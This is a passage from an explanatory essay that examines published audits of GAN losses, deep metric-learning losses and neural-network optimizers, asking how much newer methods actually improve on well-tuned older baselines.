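Many models performed poorly even on triangles. The non-saturating GAN and WGAN did well on both measures, while BEGAN and the variational autoencoder did poorly. Yet BEGAN had the second-best FID on both Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, so a method can do well on one test and poorly on the other.

### How equal were they?

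The abstract states that most models can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that there was no evidence that any of them consistently outperforms the non-saturating GAN. These are the average FIDs over the 50 seeds, with standard deviations:

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax GAN | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
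| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

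No model has the best FID on every data set. On CelebA, WGAN-GP's FID of 30.0 is far better than the non-saturating GAN's 55.0, but on MNIST its FID is three times that of the non-saturating GAN. The variational autoencoder comes last on every data set, so the study could detect a clearly worse method.

The claim about the non-saturating GAN is harder to reconcile with the table, because WGAN has a lower average on all four data sets. Its lead of 0.1 on MNIST is within the noise, but on the other three, with 50 runs of each model, its lead is more than seven standard errors. The standard deviations measure how much a single chosen setting varies between seeds, but not the uncertainty from the search for that setting. Lucic and colleagues ran only one wide search per model and data set, and another 100 random settings might have produced a better version of either model.

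NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2018 and published its reviews, in which the three reviewers noticed several of these problems. One pointed out that WGAN or WGAN-GP had the lowest FID on every data set and that the authors did not discuss it. Another wrote that the conclusions were "too strong", since similar performance on average does not mean that all GANs reach the same best score on each data set. The third thought the non-saturating GAN looked like the clear winner on the triangles and wondered why nobody had remarked on it.

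Lucic and colleagues also concluded that differences between algorithms matter less as the computing budget grows. On CelebA, however, the differences were still large after 100 settings per model, with the GANs' average scores ranging from 30.0 to 65.6. The study does show that a ranking on one data set may not hold on another, and that a lead in best scores means little when the tuning budgets are small or unequal. "Created equal" fairly describes the evidence people had for preferring one GAN to another, but it overstates how similar the GANs themselves were.

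The method had weaknesses that could have pushed the result either way. Lucic and colleagues computed the FID on test images every five epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the best value, so the test set influenced which score they reported. They did this for every model, but it probably helped those whose quality fluctuates most in training. They also excluded outlying runs from the averages, although up to 20% of runs failed for some models. Models with fewer hyperparameters were easier to tune, which they considered fair because practitioners face the same situation.

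Both the authors and the reviewers mentioned the study's most important limitation, which is that it used only one small architecture. Lucic and colleagues warned that higher-resolution images might need much larger networks, and that the differences between methods might then grow.

### Regularization mattered more than the loss

Four of the five authors took part in a follow-up with larger networks and images, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018). The study varied one component at a time, comparing three losses, two architectures and several ways of restraining the discriminator on faces at 128 × 128 pixels, photographs of bedrooms and CIFAR-10. For each combination, the researchers tried 24 settings based on values from the literature, then searched for better ones with a program that uses earlier results to pick new settings.

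The most useful component was *spectral normalization*, which divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Like the gradient penalty, it keeps the discriminator's output from changing too abruptly, but it has no penalty strength to tune. In one comparison, the non-saturating GAN needed at least six settings to get below an FID of 100 with the gradient penalty, and did better than that with only two settings of spectral normalization. Batch normalization, a standard technique in other networks, made the discriminator worse. Kurach and colleagues recommended the non-saturating loss from 2014 with spectral normalization as the default, plus a gradient penalty for those who can do the extra tuning.

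In the first study, WGAN-GP differed from the original GAN in both its loss and its penalty, so its success on CelebA does not show which of them helped. On CelebA, replacing clipping with the penalty lowered WGAN's FID from 41.3 to 30.0. DRAGAN, which adds a penalty to the original discriminator loss, scored 42.3 against 55.0 for the non-saturating GAN. On the other three data sets, both penalized versions had a higher average FID than their unpenalized counterparts. The penalty therefore seems to have helped only on CelebA, though the difficulty of tuning its extra hyperparameter may explain some of the higher scores elsewhere.

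Kurach and colleagues also found that researchers computed FID in different ways. Some compared generated images with training images, others compared them with test images, and the number of images varied. These choices could change a score by more than 10%, which is another reason not to copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper.

For a later benchmark, Kang, Shin and Park (2022) put 30 GANs into one software library, *StudioGAN*, and trained representative ones under the same conditions. According to them, the successful GANs of the time restrained the discriminator in one of two ways, with spectral normalization or with R1, a gradient penalty on real images. WGAN and its relatives had not produced good results on large data sets such as ImageNet.

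### Where later gains came from

Lucic and colleagues had suggested that improvements can come more from computing power and tuning than from new algorithms. The next record on ImageNet fits this well. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which started from an existing GAN with an FID of 18.65 and kept its loss. Showing the model 2,048 images per training step instead of 256 lowered the FID to 12.39, and making the network 50% wider lowered it to 9.54. Three further changes, two to the architecture and one to the regularization, brought it to 8.51. Scale accounts for about 90% of the improvement. Training took 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialized chips and still collapsed eventually, so Brock and colleagues used versions saved just before the collapse.

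StyleGAN, which generates very realistic faces, is a similar case. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) redesigned the generator so that the random input controls the style of the image at every layer. Before adding the new design, they improved their baseline with longer training, better settings and a smoother way of resizing images. On CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set of faces, these changes lowered the FID from 7.79 to 6.11, and the new generator lowered it further to about 5.1. Because they reported the two steps separately, readers can see that the improved baseline contributed more than the new generator. For their second set of faces, they also replaced the baseline's WGAN-GP loss with the non-saturating loss of 2014 plus R1, which worked better there.

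The audit held the architecture fixed, so no one could have used it to predict StyleGAN's gains from architecture. Nor could it have helped anyone predict the biggest change, diffusion models, which came from outside the GAN family. These models learn to remove noise from images, and generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, reached an FID of 4.59 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels and 3.94 with an added upsampling stage. They improved the architecture by testing its components one by one, and used a classifier to guide generation. Their model matched a deeper version of BigGAN with as few as 25 steps and covered the variety of the data better.

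FID may even have understated the change. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared 17 metrics with human judgments and found that FID and other common metrics do not reflect how realistic diffusion models' images look to people. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report that real ImageNet validation images have an FID of 1.68. Several recent generators have better (lower) scores, although people can still tell their images from real ones. Yang and colleagues reached 0.72 by training a generator directly on the distance that FID measures. Other versions, trained on the features of newer networks, produced better-looking images but had a worse FID.

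Some researchers suspected that GANs had fallen behind because their architectures were old. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) stripped down a successor of StyleGAN and rebuilt it as a simple modern baseline, R3GAN. On faces, the successor scored 7.52 (lower is better) and the stripped version 12.46. A new loss improved the stripped version's score only to 11.65, while a modern network architecture brought it to 7.05. They report one score per version with no measure of spread, so the small gain from the loss could be noise.

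Huang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the loss made the new architecture possible by keeping training stable. The loss scores each generated image relative to a real one and applies gradient penalties to both kinds. They tested it on artificial images made of three digits, which come in 1,000 combinations. With a penalty on real images only, training diverged under both the original loss and the new one. With both penalties, the GAN produced 693 of the combinations under the original loss and all 1,000 under the new one. This is good evidence that the choice of loss can matter, and the test does not rely on FID. They did not run the new architecture with the old loss on faces, which would have tested their argument more directly. They also tuned the final version's hyperparameters, which may explain part of its lead over StyleGAN2 after full training (an FID of 2.75 against 3.78).

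Larger GANs followed. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, built on R3GAN's loss and reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels in a single pass through the network. The best diffusion model in their comparison scored 1.35 but needed 500 passes. They found that larger versions were consistently better if they lowered the learning rate in proportion to the network's width. Without that adjustment, training often diverged, so hyperparameters remained as important as they had been in the audit. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, changed the objective more deeply, so that it pushes the generator toward one fixed pairing of noise and images. They report that this makes training much more stable, and their 112-layer network reached an FID of 1.94.

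Adversarial training has also become a way to improve diffusion models. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) describes adding a GAN loss to a diffusion model after its normal training. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) use a discriminator to turn a many-step diffusion model into a single-step one, and their generator minimizes the non-saturating loss of 2014. With a conventional discriminator head (the trainable part on top of a fixed image network), the FID was 19.02. Doubling the head's size worsened the FID to 21.52. A transformer head of the same larger size lowered it to 14.54, but training collapsed without limits on how sharply the head's output could change.

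## Did newer metric-learning losses beat those of 2006?

Deep metric learning trains a neural network to measure how similar two images are. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and training moves the embeddings of similar images closer together. A shop can then identify the product in a customer's photo by finding the nearest embeddings in its catalog, even if that product wasn't in the training data. Researchers test this ability by training on half of the classes in a dataset and searching among images from the other half. As with GANs, many of the new methods were loss functions.

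Metric-learning papers mostly use three datasets. CUB200 has 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, Cars196 has 16,185 photos of 196 car models, and Stanford Online Products (SOP) has 120,053 photos of 22,634 products, or about five per product. The usual score is *Recall@1*, the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbor belongs to the same class.

### The contrastive and triplet losses

The contrastive loss works on pairs of images. Let $d_p$ be the distance between the embeddings of two images from the same class (a positive pair), and $d_n$ the distance between two from different classes (a negative pair). The network minimizes

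$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = [d_p - m_{\text{pos}}]_+ + [m_{\text{neg}} - d_n]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ means that negative values count as zero. The loss pulls positive pairs together until they are within $m_{\text{pos}}$, which is often 0, and pushes negative pairs apart until they are at least $m_{\text{neg}}$ from each other. Every pair gets the same two thresholds, although some classes vary much more than others.

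The triplet loss avoids fixed thresholds by comparing two distances. It takes an image (the anchor), a second image from the same class and a third from another class:

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = [d_{ap} - d_{an} + m]_+.$$

Here $d_{ap}$ is the anchor's distance to the image of its own class, $d_{an}$ is its distance to the image of another class, and $m$ is the margin by which the second distance should exceed the first. If the distances are 0.50 and 0.55 and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.05. Once the gap reaches 0.1, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. Most triplets soon reach that point, so researchers use *mining* rules to pick triplets the network can still learn from.

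Many later losses give some pairs more weight than others. The Multi-Similarity loss of 2019, for example, weights each pair by how it compares with the pairs around it. Classification losses, such as CosFace and ArcFace, compare each image with a learned representative of every class instead of with other images. These two came from face recognition, and metric-learning researchers had left them out of their comparisons, although they aren't specific to faces.

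### Where the published gains came from

Metric-learning networks usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, so they can do part of the task before the new loss has any effect. Musgrave and colleagues measured the Recall@1 of three common networks at this starting point:

| Dataset | GoogLeNet | ResNet50 | BN-Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 41.1 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Cars196 (cars) | 33.9 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
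| SOP (products) | 45.2 | 52.9 | 50.7 |

Switching from GoogLeNet to BN-Inception adds 10 points on birds and 13 on cars without any metric learning. One widely cited 2017 paper claimed a large gain by comparing a new method on ResNet50 with older methods on GoogLeNet. Embedding sizes also varied, and longer embeddings tend to score higher. Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, collected the published settings and scores for CUB200, the bird dataset. The triplet loss had 42.6% with GoogLeNet and 64 numbers per embedding, while a 2017 method called the margin loss had 63.6% with ResNet50 and 128 numbers. These scores don't show how much of the difference came from the loss.

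Some advantages were visible only in the code. Several teams described simple cropping of the training images but used a more varied method that helps prevent overfitting. In the code for a 2019 paper, the researchers froze the network's batch-normalization parameters and noted that this added 2 points on CUB200, but the paper did not mention it. Most teams also had no validation set and relied on test-set feedback. Few gave confidence intervals, even though many of the claimed gains were only a few points.

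The old losses were also at a disadvantage in a 2016 comparison, in which a team tested the contrastive and triplet losses against its new lifted structure loss. From each batch of $N$ images, the team's code drew only $N/2$ pairs or $N/3$ triplets. In a batch of 32 images with four from each class, that would be 16 of 496 possible pairs and about 10 of 2,688 possible triplets. The team also set the triplet margin to 1, whereas Musgrave and colleagues found that the best value is usually around 0.1.

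A margin of 1 is very large for embeddings of length 1, which the audit used. Two unrelated embeddings of that length are typically about 1.4 apart. If two photos of the same species are 0.5 apart, the loss penalizes the network until photos of other species are 1.5 away, which is farther than unrelated images usually are.

Most later researchers copied low scores for the two old losses instead of testing the losses again, and some of those scores seem to come from the 2016 paper. That let many papers report gains of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. A single weak implementation made a series of new methods look good, including methods whose inventors had tuned them honestly.

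### A stricter score

Recall@1 depends only on the nearest neighbor and ignores how well the rest of the class is grouped. Another popular score, normalized mutual information (NMI), measures how well clusters of embeddings match the true classes, but it is misleadingly high when there are many classes. For example, a GoogLeNet with random weights had an NMI of 81% on Stanford Online Products (SOP).

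Musgrave and colleagues therefore used *mean average precision at R*, or MAP@R. For each test image, let $R$ be the number of other images in its class, and look at its $R$ nearest neighbors. Then

$$\text{MAP@R} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i),$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of the first $i$ neighbors that are correct if the $i$-th neighbor is itself correct, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all test images.

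Suppose that $R = 10$ and only the first and tenth neighbors are correct. Then $P(1) = 1$, $P(10) = 2/10$ and all other terms are 0, so MAP@R is $(1 + 0.2)/10 = 12\%$, while Recall@1 is 100%. If the first and second neighbors were the correct ones, MAP@R would rise to 20%, because correct images add more to the score when they rank higher. MAP@R reaches 100% only if all ten neighbors are correct.

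### The re-run

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, including Multi-Similarity, which they ran both with and without its own mining rule. Every method used BN-Inception, the same image preparation and batches of 32. To tune each loss, they ran 50 rounds of Bayesian optimization, a search that uses earlier results to choose the next settings. In each round, they split the training classes into four groups and trained four times, each time holding out a different group for validation. The validation images, like the test images, therefore always showed classes that were not used for training.

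They then trained each method ten times with its best settings and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals. Each of these runs produced four networks, one for each choice of training groups. Joining their 128-number embeddings gave one of 512. These are the MAP@R scores for the joined embeddings:

| Method | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no metric learning | 14.2 | 5.9 | 23.4 |
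| Triplet (2006) | 23.7 | 23.0 | 43.4 |
| Contrastive (2006) | 26.5 | 24.9 | 44.4 |
| CosFace (2018) | 26.7 | 27.6 | 46.9 |
| Best of all methods | 26.7 (CosFace) | 28.1 (Multi-Similarity) | 47.4 (ArcFace) |

On CUB200, the difference between the contrastive loss and the best method was smaller than the uncertainty, and the contrastive loss had the highest Recall@1, at 68.1%. Two newer methods, FastAP (2019) and the margin loss, scored below the contrastive loss on all three datasets.

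### Is "marginal at best" fair?

Musgrave and colleagues conclude that the real improvements over time were "marginal at best". This is fair for CUB200, and for all three datasets when compared with the gains that papers had claimed. But the best method beats the contrastive loss by 3.2 points on Cars196 (a 13% relative gain) and by 3.0 points on SOP (7%). The confidence intervals are at most half a point on either side and are far from overlapping. The best method beats the triplet loss by 5 points on Cars196 and 4 on SOP.

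Taking the best of 14 entries on each dataset exaggerates progress a little, since a user would have to know in advance which one to pick. Multi-Similarity was the best method on Cars196 but scored almost 2 points below the contrastive loss on CUB200. Its mining rule raised the score by 1.8 points on CUB200 but lowered it by 1.1 on Cars196. CosFace is a better test because it did well on all three datasets. It tied with the contrastive loss on CUB200 and beat it by 2.7 points on Cars196 and 2.5 on SOP.

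Hand's measure from 2006 is the share of the possible improvement that an old method already achieves. Starting from the pretrained network, the contrastive loss achieved 99% of the best method's improvement on CUB200, 86% on Cars196 and 87% on SOP. Thirteen years of new losses added the remaining 1% to 14%. I would call that modest rather than marginal progress, but it is nowhere near a doubling.

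The audit's own settings may also have affected the gap, especially on SOP. All five classification losses beat all the pair and triplet losses there, which suggests that the type of loss mattered more than its age. Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025), in *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, found that classification losses work well with small batches, while losses that compare images with each other need large ones and catch up at about 256 to 512 images. The 2020 audit used batches of 32. Musgrave and colleagues repeated the test with batches of 256, but only on CUB200, where the losses hardly differed. The results were roughly the same, except that FastAP caught up with the others. They also fixed the network's learning rate at one value for all losses, so the 50 rounds of tuning did not cover a setting that can matter a great deal.

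### Two other audits

Two other teams audited the same family at about the same time and ranked the old losses differently. Fehérvári and colleagues rewrote 12 methods in one software framework and tuned each with a grid search. Several older methods scored much higher than their published results. On Cars196, a 2017 method that optimizes clusters directly rose from 58.1% to 73.3%. The triplet loss rose from 51.5% to 60.9%, partly because the new test used BN-Inception instead of GoogLeNet. Some newer methods scored lower, including the ranked list loss, which dropped from 74.0% to 69.8% with a shorter embedding and without some extra features of its original network.

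Fehérvári and colleagues ranked the triplet loss last and called further comparisons with it "obsolete and unnecessary", although a method based on class averages scored slightly lower in their Cars196 results. They did not test the contrastive loss, the strongest of the old baselines. The winner, a classification loss, used embeddings of 2,048 numbers, while most others used 64. Fehérvári and colleagues considered this fair because they reduced each of the 2,048 numbers to a single bit, so both kinds of embedding took up the same storage space. Matching storage is reasonable when choosing a search system, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss.

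*Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 losses on ResNet50, averaging five runs of each. It found that methods perform much more similarly than the literature indicates, particularly on CUB200 and Cars196. It also tested the triplet loss with four mining rules, and the choice of rule made a large difference. On SOP, Recall@1 was 67.9% with random triplets, 73.6% with the "semi-hard" rule that Fehérvári and colleagues had used, and 77.4% with a rule that picks negatives across the whole range of distances. The best loss in the study scored 78.4%. The conclusion that the triplet loss was obsolete therefore applied largely to the semi-hard rule.

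Mining probably also explains why Roth and colleagues ranked the triplet loss above the contrastive loss on every dataset, while Musgrave and colleagues found the opposite. Roth's team used the best of the four mining rules with the triplet loss, while Musgrave's team used a special mining rule only for Multi-Similarity.

The two studies also tuned the losses differently. Roth and colleagues ran small grid searches around the values that each method's inventors had proposed, and chose a margin of 1 for the contrastive loss. Musgrave and colleagues searched for longer, and argue that this made the losses perform so similarly. The results support this only in part. With 128-number embeddings, the contrastive loss trailed the best loss in Recall@1 by 1.6 points on CUB200, 5.9 on Cars196 and 5.2 on SOP in Roth and colleagues' study, and by 0.4, 4.9 and 2.3 points in Musgrave and colleagues' study.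 The gap on SOP more than halved, but the gap on Cars196 shrank by only one point. The two teams also used different networks and optimizers, so tuning may not account for all of the change on SOP. The Cars196 result is more informative, because a lead that appears in two such different studies is unlikely to come from the tuning of one of them.

A single setting might explain why two audits disagreed about SoftTriple, a classification loss from 2019. On Cars196, it scored slightly below the contrastive loss in the audit by Roth and colleagues, but about 4 points above it in the one by Musgrave and colleagues. SoftTriple has its own trainable parameters, which represent each class and can have a separate learning rate. Roth and colleagues set that rate to $10^{-5}$, the same as the network's, while Musgrave and colleagues included it in their search. In the 2025 study, Berton and colleagues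 found that the best rate for such parameters was around 1, a million times the network's, and that using the network's rate for both often lowered MAP@R by more than 10%. This setting is a likely cause of the disagreement, but nobody has rerun SoftTriple in the 2020 set-up with only that rate changed.

Roth and colleagues also proposed a small change to training that occasionally swaps a negative image for a positive one, so that the network keeps more of the variation within a class. It raised the contrastive loss's score on Cars196 from 75.8% to 81.1%, compared with 81.7% for the best unmodified loss. The change therefore recovered most of what a newer loss had gained, although the evidence comes from the team that proposed it.

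### What changed afterwards

Some researchers adopted parts of the stricter protocol. DeMoor and Prevost (2024) introduced a new loss in *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* and included a "reality check" in an appendix. They re-ran the leading losses from the 2020 audit and some newer ones, tuned them by MAP@R, and reported ten runs with 95% confidence intervals, but left a full new audit to others. *Combined Hyperbolic and Euclidean Soft Triple Loss* (2025) reported MAP@R alongside the traditional recall scores but kept the conventional data splits.

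Other papers changed less. *PD-Loss* (2025) trained four rival losses instead of copying old scores, and for the two that need mining, it used suitable mining rules from Musgrave's public software library. But it relied mainly on recall and tuned the baselines on the training data rather than on separate validation classes. Researchers are still comparing losses, as in *Variance & Greediness* (2026).

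*Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (Bhatnagar and Ahuja, 2024) makes the strongest claim of a clear gain. In most losses, the pull between two images of the same class stays constant or grows with their distance. In this one it weakens with distance, so an unusual photo is drawn to similar ones nearby instead of to the whole class. With ResNet50, its Recall@1 was 73.4% on CUB200, 92.7% on Cars196 and 82.9% on SOP, compared with 71.4%, 89.6% and 81.4% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. The standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.3 points, but the paper gives none for the other methods, whose scores came mostly from earlier papers.

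They also ran a more direct test, changing only the loss to a contrastive one whose pull grows with distance. That version scored 68.3%, 85.2% and 79.4%, 3.5 to 7.5 points lower. This is good evidence that the idea helps, although details chosen for one loss may not suit the other. Bhatnagar and Ahuja report that their method also outperformed earlier ones under the 2020 audit's protocol and metrics. That would be the kind of gain the audit failed to find, but the inventors measured it themselves, so a neutral team would still need to confirm it with equal tuning for the rival methods.

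Berton and colleagues ran the broadest later comparison, with tens of thousands of training runs, a validation set, three seeds and MAP@R. They used DINOv2, a much stronger pretrained network, and began with 34 losses, searching for the best learning rates for each. The contrastive and triplet losses were both among the best 12. On CUB200 and Cars196, the choice among those 12 mattered little and the results were noisy. Even giving random labels to 32% of the training images had little effect on these two datasets. On SOP and a large collection of animal and plant photos, the best choice depended on the batch size. They recommend Multi-Similarity or a newer loss, Threshold-Consistent Margin, for users with enough memory for large batches, and CosFace or ArcFace for others.

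Better pretrained networks have made CUB200 a poor test of new losses. Berton and colleagues found that DINOv2 did about as well on CUB200 without fine-tuning as with it. In the comparison by Bhatnagar and Ahuja, a small vision transformer that had never been trained with a metric-learning loss scored 83.1% on CUB200, almost 10 points more than a ResNet50 trained with their new loss. Fine-tuning with a metric-learning loss still helps on Cars196, where it raised the same transformer's score from 47.8% to 91.5%.

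## Do newer optimizers beat a well-tuned Adam?

Optimizers are the rules that update a network's weights to lower its loss. Adam and its successor AdamW have been the usual choices for about a decade, although researchers have proposed more than a hundred alternatives. Most alternatives that adjust each weight separately offer little improvement over a well-tuned AdamW. Muon and SOAP, which treat a whole matrix of weights together, do better, but researchers still disagree about how much better.

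### From single weights to whole matrices

After each batch of training data, the computer calculates the gradient $g$, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the oldest method, moves every weight against its gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha g,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If one weight has a gradient of 1 and another has a gradient of 0.01, SGD moves the first 100 times as far.

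Adam evens this out by dividing $m$, the running average of a weight's gradients, by the square root of $v$, the running average of their squares. AdamW adds one term to Adam's rule:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \alpha\lambda\theta.$$

The last term, called *weight decay*, shrinks every weight a little at each step. If the gradients stay the same, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, so both weights in the example move by about $\alpha$.

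AdamW treats the weights as a long list of unrelated numbers. Most of them actually belong to matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. Suppose that the running average of the gradients for a tiny matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix stretches inputs in the direction $(1, 1)$ by a factor of 1.9 and inputs in the direction $(1, -1)$ by a factor of 0.1. These factors are its *singular values*. With steady gradients, AdamW divides every entry by its own size, so its update consists of four ones. This update changes the network's response only to inputs in the first direction.

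Muon keeps the directions but makes the factors equal. Any matrix can be written as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the singular values and $U$ and $V$ contain the directions. Muon leaves out $\Sigma$:

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, U V^\top - \alpha\lambda W.$$

In the example, $UV^\top$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it acts equally strongly in both directions. Calculating $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and repeats a short calculation, usually five times:

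$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X.$$

With the standard values for $a$, $b$ and $c$ (3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315), a singular value of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and to about 1 after two. Muon does this only for the weight matrices in the network's hidden layers, and AdamW updates the other weights, including the embeddings that represent words.

SOAP is based on an older optimizer called Shampoo. SOAP keeps running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$, where $G$ is the gradient matrix, to learn which entries tend to change together. It then rotates the gradient so that the main directions become separate entries, applies Adam to the rotated gradient and rotates the result back. In the example, this gives the same update as Muon. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Shampoo without its running averages is the same as Muon. Muon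 needs less memory than AdamW but more computation, while SOAP needs more of both.

### Fifteen optimizers on eight small problems

The field was crowded before Muon and SOAP existed. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Robin Schmidt, Frank Schneider and Philipp Hennig listed over 100 optimizers for deep learning. For most of them, the only published test came from the inventors. The team tested 15 popular ones on eight problems: four image classification tasks, two variational autoencoders, an artificial minimization problem, and a small network that learned to predict text from *War and Peace*.

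The team tested each optimizer with tuning budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 runs, and with four schedules for changing the learning rate during training. The one-run budget used the default settings. For the larger budgets, the team drew settings at random, then repeated the run with the best validation score using ten seeds. This took 53,760 runs, or 112 for every combination of optimizer, problem and schedule.

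No optimizer was best on every problem, and none of the newer ones consistently beat Adam. Nesterov momentum, a variant of SGD, often outperformed Adam on image classification, and RMSProp, a predecessor of Adam, did best on text. Rankings also changed with the tuning budget and the learning-rate schedule. Tuning brought moderate gains. With a constant learning rate, 50 tuning runs improved the median result by 3.4% over the default settings, while 75 runs combined with a schedule improved it by 5.2%.

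Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them for the same computing time. On six of the eight problems, for example, the better of untuned Adam and untuned AdaBound (a variant of Adam) scored within the range of the tuned optimizers. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is because each optimizer has a built-in learning-rate schedule, so switching optimizers resembles trying another schedule. If so, changing an old optimizer's settings could achieve part of what some new optimizers do.

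The result depends on the search spaces, as in any comparison of optimizers. Where an optimizer's inventors gave no guidance, the team used similar ranges for similarly named hyperparameters. It also left Adam's $\epsilon$ at its default.

A more important limit is that Schmidt and colleagues used no large image dataset and no transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, because testing so many combinations on large models would have taken too much computation. They also chose only methods that treat each weight separately. Shampoo was on their long list but not among the 15 they tested. They therefore based their remark that "there are now enough optimizers" on tests that left out the kind of optimizer that later did best.

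### The under-tuned AdamW baseline

Language models have made a poor choice of optimizer much more expensive. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, made up over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3. An optimizer that reached the same loss with half the text would cut that training cost almost in half. The researchers who introduced Sophia, MARS and several other optimizers claimed speedups of about 2× over AdamW, as did researchers who scaled up Muon. SOAP's inventors claimed 1.4×.

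Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025, revised October 2026) tested these claims with 11 optimizers, including AdamW, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Many earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW train up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore train twice as fast as this baseline without being any better than well-tuned AdamW. In Wen and colleagues' own set-up, the best learning rate for AdamW at a similar model size was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value.

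Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data. Wen and colleagues found that this made AdamW work best with a much lower learning rate than it would need on shuffled data. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW in models below 500 million parameters. SOAP's inventors searched separately for good AdamW settings, and their claim came closest to the audit's findings.

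Giving every optimizer the same hyperparameters would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this in six settings with models of 130 to 520 million parameters. In six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with model size or the amount of text.

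Fully tuning every method at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so the researchers fitted a formula to the best settings from the smaller runs and used it to predict settings for this size. To check the predictions, they fully tuned AdamW once at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one.

To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of text $D$:

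$$\hat{L}(D) = aD^{-b} + c.$$

They then used the curve to find how many tokens (words or pieces of words) AdamW would need to match a rival optimizer's loss. If Muon reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, Muon's speedup is 1.3×.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. In models of up to 520 million parameters, the methods that work on whole matrices, including Muon and SOAP, were about 1.3 times as fast, while those that adjust each weight separately averaged less than 1.2 times. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for Muon, SOAP, and NAdamW, which is AdamW with a small change to its momentum. Lower loss also no longer led to higher test scores. After training on 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% on ten standard tests and the Muon model averaged 67.0%.

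The best optimizer also depended on the length of training. A common rule of thumb, the Chinchilla ratio, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Muon was best at one to four times this amount, but SOAP and a related method called Kron overtook it at eight times. Rankings could also change during training. Researchers usually lower the learning rate toward the end, and the loss curves of two optimizers may cross more than once during this phase. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing optimizers only after training has finished.

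### Why another audit ranked Muon lower

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), a similar audit from about the same time, ranked the optimizers differently. The team trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix and MARS performed best at the largest size. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower running average to AdamW, and MARS tries to filter noise out of the gradients. Both adjust each weight separately.

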